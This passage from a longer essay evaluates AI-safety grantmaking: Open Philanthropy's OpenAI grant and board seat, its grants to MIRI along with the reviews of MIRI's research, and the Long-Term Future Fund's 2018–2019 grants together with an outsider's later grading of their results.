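Moskovitz also argued that OpenAI gave up little by offering the seat. Young companies often give seats to their main backers, and he remembered Altman inviting them in a friendly way, with no pressure to accept. If so, OpenAI was not desperate for the money, which supports the argument that the grant did not speed it up, but it also means Open Philanthropy had little influence over OpenAI. Another forum writer made this point after Altman's return in 2023, arguing that the safety-minded directors had only ever had the power that Altman gave them.

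The seat is most likely to have mattered in the vote to dismiss Altman. Toner was one of four directors on the six-member board who voted for it. The vote would still have passed, three to two, if her seat had been empty, but it would have tied three to three if an ally of Altman had held the seat. So the grant may have made the dismissal possible, but only if Toner owed her seat to Karnofsky and someone friendlier to Altman would otherwise have held it.

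Some defenders think buying the board seat was sensible and the mistake was failing to keep it. On this view, the errors came in 2020 and 2021, when the arrangement lapsed and Karnofsky left, and people have examined those decisions much less than the original grant.

### The people who went to work at OpenAI

Greenblatt thought that staff mattered far more than money. In replies under Remmelt's question, he guessed that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. He noted that most people he talked to would give a lower estimate, and that most of these people were not there because of the grant. He still thought their presence had probably been good overall because of their safety work and influence, though he did not think their work on making AI more capable was good in itself.

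Nobody has counted how many people the grant drew to OpenAI. Fowler's evidence was his impression from conferences and job boards. People had other reasons to go, including job recommendations from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Dario Amodei and Christiano were already at OpenAI before the grant.

The original announcement makes it hard to accept defenders' reply that the grant was a partnership and not an endorsement. Open Philanthropy (2017) described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It also expected close involvement with such a laboratory to improve the careers open to people who wanted to do safety work. It wanted some of these people to work at leading laboratories, so increasing the number of recruits was partly the grant's purpose. Hoffman warned in 2017 that others would read the grant as expert approval.

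The harm also depends on who would have done the work instead. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent. That is hard to reconcile with a speed-up of three years. Both men could be right, though, since Karnofsky was describing an industry with many strong competitors and Greenblatt was looking back to a time when there were few.

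Karnofsky added that companies that lose safety staff tend to fill the vacancies with capabilities researchers. That weakens the case for the grant, since a safety researcher it drew to OpenAI may partly have replaced a capabilities researcher who would otherwise have been moved to safety work. He also said that people who chose the company that needed them more over the more responsible one seemed to have been disappointed. He would now send eight or nine out of ten safety-minded people to the most responsible company they can find.

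### A slightly faster race for a safer laboratory

A commenter, NickLaing, objected that Greenblatt had ignored the most important danger, which was that the grant might have sped up the race between AI companies. He thought that even a 0.001% contribution to the speed-up could have made the grant strongly harmful. Greenblatt replied that a race 0.001% faster would be an amazingly good trade for an OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but admitted that the true speed-up was probably far larger. NickLaing liked the argument and guessed that a speed-up of about 0.1% would outweigh the 5%, but said that a decent counterargument could change his mind.

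Comparing the grant's harm and benefit requires a common unit, such as percentage points of catastrophe risk. The harm is the number of years of preparation lost, multiplied by the risk each lost year adds. The benefit is the product of three factors: the increase in OpenAI's alignment effort, measured in doublings; the risk each doubling would remove if OpenAI built the decisive system; and the chance that OpenAI builds it.

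Suppose that transformative AI was 20 years away in 2017 and that each lost year adds one percentage point of risk. Suppose also that doubling OpenAI's alignment effort would remove two points if OpenAI got there first, which has a 30% chance of happening. A 5% increase in effort then removes 0.05 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.03 points. The inputs are invented, but they show how the trade works:

| Speed-up of the race | Preparation time lost | Risk added (points) | Net change in risk (points) |
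|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | under 2 hours | 0.0002 | −0.03 |
| 0.1% | 7 days | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.15% | 11 days | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1% | 73 days | 0.2 | +0.17 |

Greenblatt's trade is excellent on these numbers, and NickLaing's 0.1% still leaves a small gain. But the grant becomes harmful if it advanced the field by more than 11 days. If OpenAI could not have replaced the money, the grant paid for nearly a year of work at OpenAI's 2017 size. If OpenAI was then responsible for 3% of the field's progress, a year of that work would have advanced the field by 11 days.

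The effect of the recruits could be larger. If longtermist staff sped up AI by six months, the grant would have to be responsible for 6% of that effect to reach the 11-day limit. If they sped it up by three years, 1% would be enough. Even if Greenblatt is right that the grant brought in only a small minority of these people, it could still have done more harm than good through them. However, some of the recruits did safety work, which counts in the grant's favor.

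The benefit is just as uncertain. Greenblatt chose 5% for the sake of argument, and nobody has published evidence of how much alignment work the seat added or how long the effect lasted. If it added none, any speed-up makes the grant harmful. If doubling OpenAI's alignment effort would reduce risk by 20 percentage points instead of two, the grant's benefit would offset a speed-up of up to 110 days.

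Whether the grant was a mistake therefore depends mostly on how many people it brought to OpenAI and how much safety work the board seat produced. Outsiders have no good figure for either, so anyone confident that the grant was good or bad overall is relying on private information or guessing.

### Was it a bad decision in 2017?

Fowler criticized the decision itself, writing that OpenAI was putting new capabilities ahead of safety and that this was the default outcome, because companies and people rarely turn down huge profits and power. He added that decision-makers who face no consequences for terrible decisions have nothing at stake.

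Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by the partnership, not by a claim that it would make OpenAI faster or better. He argued that even if OpenAI was bad, that would not show that the grant was bad. Fowler then added that the board had failed to remove Altman, that the grant had helped OpenAI look safe, that it had funded a group whose stated aim was to build AGI, and that the same money could have paid for an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about ten years.

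Shlegeris accepted that an obviously bad decision should count against the people who made it, but he didn't think Fowler had shown that the grant was one. When the board dismissed Altman, bettors on prediction markets thought there was a real chance he would stay out. If he had, Shlegeris argued, Fowler would probably not be calling the seat's effect on OpenAI's governance disappointing. Fowler moved slightly towards this view, but pointed out that Open Philanthropy had known OpenAI much better than the bettors did.

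Shlegeris's reply refutes the claim that the grant was obviously bad. The failure of one vote in 2023 is weak evidence about a choice made six years earlier. Several people in the discussion also noted that OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017. Fowler answered that nonprofits can pursue wealth and power too, which is true but doesn't show that anyone should have foreseen what happened. Open Philanthropy also got one important prediction right when it judged OpenAI fairly likely to become extraordinarily important if transformative AI came early.

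Even if the partnership was the purpose of the grant, a narrower criticism holds, because the money and the endorsement could still do harm and the published case for the grant did not weigh that harm. Karnofsky told Patel that he wanted to avoid acting on a theory that was wrong "in a way that we could have known" with a little more homework. Open Philanthropy did a fair amount of homework before this grant. Its staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders and consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups. But the published reasoning does not consider what would happen to the partnership if OpenAI turned to investors for the billions of dollars its leaders were then realising they needed.

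Open Philanthropy might have learned this by asking directly about OpenAI's future computing costs. It could also have asked for a longer board term or the right to name Karnofsky's successor, though OpenAI might have refused. So Open Philanthropy's gamble was defensible given what it knew, but it prepared poorly for a change in OpenAI. One participant in the 2024 discussion made a similar distinction, judging that the attempt had probably done net harm but had looked great beforehand.

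### Who should answer for it

Fowler wanted consequences for everyone involved, and he named Karnofsky and Christiano. He also wanted objective third parties to re-examine every major decision they had taken part in. When someone asked who these objective people were, he agreed it would be better to look for people who had predicted the problem at the time.

One commenter called the post scapegoating and recommended the blameless reviews that Google's engineers hold after failures. These reviews assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for causes in systems and procedures. People who expect punishment hide what they know, and nobody can reconstruct the OpenAI partnership without help from those who ran it.

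Another commenter replied that a blameless review works inside a company, where a manager has authority over the staff and can order changes. Open Philanthropy was the field's main funder, and nobody on the forum could order it to do anything. That objection is fair, but Moskovitz and Tuna, the only people with authority over the grantmakers, could have asked for such a review.

Others worried that if grantmakers lose influence whenever a bold grant goes wrong, but nobody notices the good grants they failed to make, they will avoid funding anything unusual. One writer proposed being lenient about wasted money but stricter about grants that carried a clear risk of serious harm from the start. Another suggested judging leaders by how they had treated people who disagreed with them, with more patience for a leader who admitted that a decision was a close call and turned out to be wrong than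 for one who dismissed critics.

Open Philanthropy's record on that second standard is mixed. It disclosed the personal ties and outlined its reasons for the grant, so critics could respond to those, but they could not respond to the reasoning it left unpublished.

### The missing review

In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* (4 July 2022), Magnuson reported that he had searched Open Philanthropy's website and the forum and found no such review. He noticed that Open Philanthropy had made no further grants to OpenAI and inferred that it had not come to see OpenAI as a significant force for good. Neel Nanda's simpler explanation was that OpenAI had been able to take investors' money since 2019 and so no longer needed a philanthropist's. Both explanations fit the lack of a second grant, and a published review would have shown which was right.

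In April 2024 the grant's web page still had only the original reasoning, and no review has appeared since. Confidentiality may explain part of this, since directors can't freely publish what happens in board meetings. Karnofsky's marriage to a founder of a rival company also made any public judgment from him awkward. But Open Philanthropy could have answered some of its own follow-up questions without revealing anything private, such as whether it still agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks or whether the partnership had changed its thinking.

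Critics have also asked how much Karnofsky knew about OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements, under which departing employees promised not to criticise the company. When someone raised the subject with him in 2022, after he had left the board, he replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and that he had not signed one. One critic complained in 2024 that he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI, or Toner, who was a director in 2022.

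In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky reconsidered part of the thinking behind the grant, though he did not discuss the grant itself. He said he had become less positive about unusual governance structures for AI companies. Around 2020 he had been "kind of desperate" for something that seemed solid, when much other work on AI risk was achieving little and might even have been harmful. He had since come to see such structures as riskier, because they can fail in unexpected ways and cause a backlash, though he did not call them useless. He also accepted that the total effect of his work might turn out to be negative, and told listeners not to simply trust him, given his family's large financial stake in Anthropic.

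Christiano, whose advice Open Philanthropy relied on in 2017, has since decided that a seat on OpenAI's board is worth having. When he joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, he wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He also asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Karnofsky's four years on the same board have left very little that an outsider could verify.

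## Grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about half as much money as it gave OpenAI. The MIRI grants are easier to judge because experts reviewed MIRI's research before the first grant, and MIRI later published an assessment of its own work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was wrong. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and to mathematical research in 2013.

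### The research

MIRI's mathematical programme, which it called agent foundations, aimed to describe how an ideal reasoner would think and make decisions if it had limited time to compute and had to reason about itself.

One of the problems is logical uncertainty. Nobody knows the digit of pi in position 10^100, so a sensible person would say there is a one in ten chance that it is 7. Ordinary probability theory allows only a probability of zero or one, because the definition of pi already determines the digit. MIRI wanted a theory that allows a probability of one in ten and still obeys basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all ten digits add up to one.

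By early 2016 MIRI had two partial answers. One method was consistent with known logical relations, so the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never added up to more than one. The other was based on patterns, so after many digits of pi it would give a distant digit the same probability of being 3 as of being 5. The simplest versions of the two methods conflicted, and attempts to combine them led to a result called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The prices are good enough if no trader using a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. MIRI's researchers proved that a computer program can produce such prices, though far too slowly for practical use.

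Another problem is self-reference. An AI system that rewrites its own software might have to prove that the new version is safe, and Gödel's theorems limit what a logical system can prove about itself. One MIRI paper presents a tool for chains of programs in which each program checks the next, up to a depth chosen in advance. A simple test case is an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite one particular file.

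Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, did not expect advanced AI to run on formal logic. In Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, he argued that people need a principled understanding of how an AI system reasons to be confident that it is safe. He said he differed from Open Philanthropy's advisers in thinking that alignment would be much harder without that understanding, and in being more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

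### The reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work and received four papers and an early, unpublished version of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each paper. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered for safety. Only he and Christiano reviewed the logical induction result, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential.

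Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that opinions differed a lot between papers. The outside reviewer of the self-reference paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One outside reviewer of the pattern-learning paper thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two, and another found gaps in its proofs. The advisers also rated the papers against other approaches to AI safety. Of the four published ratings, one was "fairly typical" and three were at or near "less promising than usual".

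Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

Soares had predicted much of this. Before the reviews, he gave the paper on logical relations a 20% chance of a good outside review, the self-reference paper 10% and the pattern-learning paper 8%. He was too pessimistic about the self-reference paper. He had also said he would be surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. MIRI later posted clarifications to the proofs. Soares agreed with nearly all of the "day or two" review, because he too thought the paper mattered mainly in combination with the other one.

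Poor reviews are weak evidence against research if good work would also have received them. Suppose that good research of this kind impresses a reviewer 20% of the time and poor research 5% of the time. One unimpressed reviewer lowers the probability that the research is good from 50% to only 46%. Several such reviews are stronger evidence, but only if the reviewers don't share a blind spot.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It was unsure of its assessment, wanted more people and more varied ideas in a tiny field, and thought MIRI deserved some support for having explained the alignment problem early. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time the review had taken. It expected to renew the grant once, but said it was unlikely to keep renewing after two or three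 years without a stronger case for the research.

### The renewals

The four grants for general support came to $14,606,250:

| Year | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff decision after the technical reviews |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff decision after one new review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Combined judgments of a committee |
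| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Combined judgments of the same committee |

The 2019 figure includes money Open Philanthropy added that November. A separate Open Philanthropy grant of $150,000 supported a MIRI project to retrain people for AI safety work. For 2020, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records only $6,243,750. When MIRI (2020) announced the grant, it said the remaining $1.46 million would come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy then ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders paid his share.

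The 2017 grant was seven and a half times the size of the first, or two and a half times as much per year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives two main reasons for the increase. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, whereas in 2016 Open Philanthropy had found no comparable researcher who was as enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants since then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research.

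Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to fund more than half of a grantee's budget, so that grantees would stay independent. In 2020 its share was expected to reach about 60%.

For the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that its committee for effective altruism support had set the amounts. It mentioned no new technical review.

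### MIRI's own verdict

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to a new programme, most of which it kept private. It sought foundations for AI that would be easier to align and not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. In December 2020, ten months after the largest grant, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project.

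MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He wrote that the field had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that politicians and the public had been more receptive than expected. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research and should produce technical work that regulators could use.

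The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. According to *MIRI updates* (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this work producing significant results in time. A MIRI employee commented that the team's existence had still been good on balance, and a reader asked for a post-mortem. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that several of the researchers had resumed the work at another organisation.

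### Were the sceptical reviewers right?

The failure that Soares admitted in 2020 does not show whether the reviewers were right about agent foundations, because he was writing about the programme that had replaced it as MIRI's main effort. MIRI's decision to part with its agent foundations team is better evidence. In 2016 the advisers had said that this research would be of little use if deep learning soon led to powerful AI. By 2024 MIRI's leaders expected roughly that, and they stopped funding the research because they thought too little time was left for it.

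MIRI's leaders never accepted the advisers' other main belief, that different safety research was more promising. Bourgon wrote that most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties. The disagreement depends on whether people can align an AI system much smarter than themselves without the kind of theory MIRI wanted, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

The reviewers look less prescient about the quality of the work. They saw little merit in the two papers on logical uncertainty, which soon led to the result that impressed the 2017 reviewer. One adviser had thought it "very possible" that he or she had misjudged the paper on logical relations. However, excellent mathematics does not necessarily improve safety.

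### Were the grants sound bets?

Under hits-based giving, a grant that failed may still have been a sound bet. To judge whether it was, a reviewer would need the funder's estimates of the chance of success and the size of the benefit, as well as the best alternative use of the money. The grant write-ups contain no such numbers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A reviewer can still compare each grant with what the funder knew at the time.

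The 2016 grant still looks like a good decision. Open Philanthropy investigated thoroughly, published its doubts and kept the sum small, and several of its reasons for making the grant did not depend on the research succeeding.

The 2017 grant relied heavily on one favourable review. With the invented numbers used above, one impressed reviewer would raise the probability that the research is good from 50% to 80%, or to only 55% if seven other reviewers were unimpressed. The actual evidence was somewhat stronger because the new reviewer was unusually well qualified and was judging a better result. But the review covered logical induction, and MIRI was already putting its main effort into something else.

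The 2020 grant is the hardest to defend. In December 2019, MIRI said publicly that it was disappointed with the new programme's concrete results, although it felt it was making steady progress. Two months later, Open Philanthropy awarded its largest grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that renewals at this stage would need a stronger case for the research, but it published no such case. The committee may have seen private work or had good reasons that it did not disclose. Still, the public evidence weakened as the grants grew, and about 70% of the money came in 2019 and 2020.

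### Did MIRI's influence justify the money?

MIRI had clearly influenced the field by 2016. Open Philanthropy credited it with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, inspiring other researchers, and giving substantial early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy later funded. The grants came too late to have caused these achievements, though they could reward them. Anyone who justifies the grants by their influence has to show later effects that would not have happened if MIRI had been smaller.

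In 2020 Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and mentored two newcomers to the field. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other safety groups, including Redwood Research. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an essay in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs. It was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Bourgon spoke at a Senate forum on AI that year.

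People disagree about whether this influence was good. Open Philanthropy worried in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, and anyone who thinks a halt to AI progress would be harmful will consider MIRI's recent campaign harmful too. The *Time* essay came about a year after the 2020 grant was due to run out. The grants helped MIRI survive until then, but Yudkowsky had been publicising the problem for 15 years before the first grant and would probably have written something similar without the money.

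## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants of 2018 and 2019

Open Philanthropy explained its grants to MIRI less as they grew. By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives away money from many donors, published long explanations of its grants for a while in 2018 and 2019. It included its doubts, and it did this even for grants as small as $10,000. In 2021, someone outside the fund graded the results of these grants.

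### From one manager to a committee

The fund's first manager, Nick Beckstead, made two rounds of grants, mostly to established organisations, and published little about his reasons. In 2018 a committee of volunteers took over and began making more grants, many of them speculative and made to individuals. Its members included Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, and Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong and wrote most of the explanations for the committee's grants.

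EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150, chosen from nearly 100 applications. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, received $150,000, and MIRI and the alignment nonprofit Ought received $50,000 each. The other 18 grants went to individuals and small projects and averaged about $35,000.

The committee changed its method halfway through. It had started by scoring applications, but some members were unhappy that the top scores went to grants everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was excited about. Under the new rules, each member could propose some grants largely on personal judgment, unless a colleague vetoed them. Only one grant joined the list and one dropped off, even though the new rules should have favoured the unusual bets that hits-based giving depends on.

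Habryka tried to give his real reasons for recommending a grant, even when he could think of others that were easier to defend. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects, although he thought this line of research was very unlikely to solve the core problems. He admired how Turner had taught himself the subject, and he relied on other researchers' enthusiasm for the work itself. He also recommended a grant to a housemate who was a researcher, and said he had seen no externally verifiable evidence of this person's competence.

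Other explanations were less detailed. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, one of whom had founded a company with him. In each case he wrote that the research was promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he and the researcher talked.

### The disputed grants

The list drew more than 180 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many concerned a proposal to spend $28,000 on copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* for about 650 contestants at two mathematics olympiads. The book is a fan novel by MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would. It is about 2,000 pages long, and a four-volume set cost up to $43.

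Habryka argued that the book had brought a substantial number of the community's best people into it, and that olympiad contestants were very able and had not yet settled on careers. He did not know the applicant and called the team the weakest link in his argument.

One critic replied that there was no evidence that this was among the best uses of $28,000. The critic argued that introductory books on effective altruism were cheaper, a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free online, and olympiad winners could already reason well. Others worried about the fund's reputation, or thought that such a long book would put people off and that a booklet of the first chapters would work better.

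Habryka answered that the olympiads' organisers had read the book and were keen to give it as a prize. He thought a good first impression on a top contestant was easily worth $50. He also rejected the critic's standard of evidence, arguing that grantmakers should fund whatever they think will work best and then explain as much as they can, without limiting themselves to evidence that is easy to share. That is a fair defence of hits-based giving, but it requires donors to trust the grantmaker's judgment, which they have little reason to do unless someone checks the results later. A survey of the contestants after a few years would have given donors some evidence.

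The committee also recommended $20,000 for a former CFAR instructor who was recovering from burnout and wanted a year to think and try new projects. Critics said someone with two years in the field should have more to show. One saw the grant as part of a history of giving easy money to members of the San Francisco Bay Area community. Habryka said low salaries had left staff like her without savings to live on while they recovered. He added that he would probably not support a renewal unless she had an exciting new project.

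The fund paid for neither project. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had the final say, rejected the second as outside the fund's usual scope. Both went ahead with money from private donors, although one commenter had counted them among 20 recommendations, out of 23, that other funders would have missed.

The largest grant of the round, $150,000 to CFAR, drew a different objection. Habryka had written that CFAR's founding staff had left and that the remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops he valued most. A commenter asked why he would then give the money with no conditions. Habryka replied that conditions encourage an organisation to do the minimum and to be less open with its funder. CFAR had also skipped its usual fundraiser while it investigated its own mishandling of a community dispute, and without a grant it might have had to dismiss much of its staff.

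Several people objected that knowing a committee member seemed to help applicants. Habryka said he had never dealt directly with about six of the grantees he wrote about, but he agreed that recommendations from people he trusted mattered a great deal. Checking a stranger properly took five to ten extra hours, and without such checks he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. The committee had turned down some good plans because it had no time to find out about the applicant.

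Someone also asked whether the fund would follow up on its grants. Habryka said he would like to but lacked the time, so he expected to look back at a grant when its recipient applied for another. This approach would miss anyone who never reapplied, including people who had given up.

### An outsider grades the grants

In June 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere published *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a follow-up that the fund had not done itself. It covered the grant rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April round, suggested the project.

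Sempere searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and judged the grant from what he found. He contacted few people, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without help. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five groups:

| Result | Grants | Money | Share of money |
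|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

He did not publish separate results for the two rounds, so readers cannot tell from his figures whether the committee's choices improved between them. The committee granted most of the money in April 2019.

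When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere said he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

Sempere published two of his assessments in full. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. In 2019 a scornful commenter had described it as paying for "unsuccessful youtube videos". Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and thought that even 30 cents would be cheap. But he said the videos' value depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he could not measure.

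The other grant was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, when it began to support itself. By 2021 it was holding 8 to 12 online events a week with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

That rating looks generous given the fund's original reasons for the grant. In 2019 EA Funds already described Kocherga as self-sustaining, with roughly 100 attendees a week. Habryka hoped the grant would help talented people and ideas move from Russia to the groups working on the long-term future, but Sempere's published assessment does not mention whether this happened. Keeping the centre open may well have been worth $50,000, but the evidence that the grant kept it open comes from the grant's recipient.

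### The private ratings

Sempere kept the other individual ratings private. He thought many grantees would find public grades unfair or stressful. He also thought people who had produced nothing might feel worse or be treated badly, even though most had probably taken a reasonable risk. His judgments were also speculative, and a mistake could do a grantee disproportionate harm. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful.

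These are good reasons, especially when the grantee is one person living on $30,000. But as one commenter pointed out, a success rate means little to readers who cannot see which grants the reviewer counted as failures. Readers also cannot correct a wrong rating.

Readers also cannot compare the ratings with the fund's own explanations. In April 2019 Habryka recorded which grants he felt confident about and which he doubted. With the ratings, readers could check whether his confidence had predicted success, or whether the grants that critics attacked had done worse than the rest. Sempere could still publish such a comparison without naming anyone, for example by giving the average result for the grants Habryka had doubted. With only 23 grants, the comparison would be weak evidence and some grantees might be identifiable, but it would test the fund's judgment more directly than the overall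 totals do.

Gooen, who read the private version, said few of the ratings surprised him and that regular readers of the two forums could probably guess most of them.

### How much the grades reveal

Sempere called his result a success rate of 30 to 40%. He found it disappointing at first, but allowed that it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One commenter thought the results were so good that the fund must be too cautious. Another noted that, excluding the unknowns, about as many grants had beaten expectations as had fallen short, and took this as a sign that the fund had predicted its results well.

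The six unknown grants alone could account for much of this disagreement. The share of grants that did at least as well as expected is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Weighted by money, the range widens to 41–76%, because the unknown grants were larger, averaging $48,000 against $30,000 for the others. Sempere at first assumed that grantees he could not find online had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

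The categories also fit hits-based giving poorly. Sempere's top group would include both a grant that did slightly better than expected and one that changed the field. A commenter pointed out that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the total benefit, and Sempere agreed that he would have liked more categories. The word "expected" is also a problem, because a grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing is expected to achieve nothing, but Sempere would presumably have called that result unsuccessful.

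He found that people who had experience of the work they proposed did much better than those who didn't. In the comments he added that conferences and workshops had generally gone ahead as planned, and that most individual researchers had visibly done well. Funders could use these results to choose safer grants. But people who have already done the work unpaid are the most likely to continue without a grant, so their success may owe less to the money. Miles, for example, was already earning about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters.

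Sempere also suspected that his own review might suffer from hindsight bias. The researchers who had done badly seemed to have had vaguer plans, but he might have been calling their plans vague because he knew they had failed. A better design would use two reviewers, one to rate the plans from the 2019 explanations without knowing what happened next, and another to rate the results without seeing those scores. The first reviewer would have to be new to the field, since most people in it know what became of Miles.

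A more thorough review need not have been expensive. Spending ten hours on each of the 28 grants would take 280 hours and, at $85 an hour, cost about $24,000, or 2.4% of the money granted. That rate is a commenter's 2019 estimate of what staff time at the Centre for Effective Altruism was worth. The head of EA Funds welcomed Sempere's review and encouraged others to do more. Someone suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that forum readers rated highly, whatever its conclusions.

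### What the managers said later

EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) still gave long explanations for the fund's next round of grants, which totaled $415,697. For the November round, Habryka gave only short reasons in *Long-Term Future Fund* and promised more detail later. Many reports in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) were very detailed again, but by then the fund was reassuring applicants who would prefer a less detailed report.

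Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, stopped requiring the reports because the managers could not keep up with applications. She also let grantees ask to stay out of the public record. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written when she stepped down, Bergal (2023) wrote that 11% of the money recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 was for grants without any public report. She thought making more good grants mattered more than explaining them, but accepted that others might disagree.

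In 2020 the fund made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it made 263, worth about $9.1 million, and the share of applications it approved rose from 16% to 30%. The higher approval rate could mean better applicants or a lower bar, and Bergal saw no particular reason to think that the grants had got worse. She did think the service had got worse, since managers worked only a few hours a week and some applicants waited a very long time for an answer. She also wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Usually a single manager examined an application before Bergal or a colleague gave it a second look.

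Bergal judged the fund's overall impact to be positive. She named seven grantees whose grants she considered great, including Miles, the prediction site Manifold Markets and SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Listing successes is a reasonable way to assess hits-based giving, but she named no failures and did not say how much each grantee had achieved or what would have happened without the fund. Miles is the only one of the seven who also appears in Sempere's published examples, and Bergal and Sempere agree about him.

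Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, was more critical. In a comment on Bergal's post, she wrote that busy managers had relied on their personal networks, so the fund easily supported people from the effective altruism and rationalist communities and often missed promising outsiders. She had decided not to return, partly because she doubted it was wise to move money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Critics had raised much the same objection in 2019, and Habryka had attributed the problem to a lack of time. Four years later the fund handled several times as many applications, still with part-time managers.

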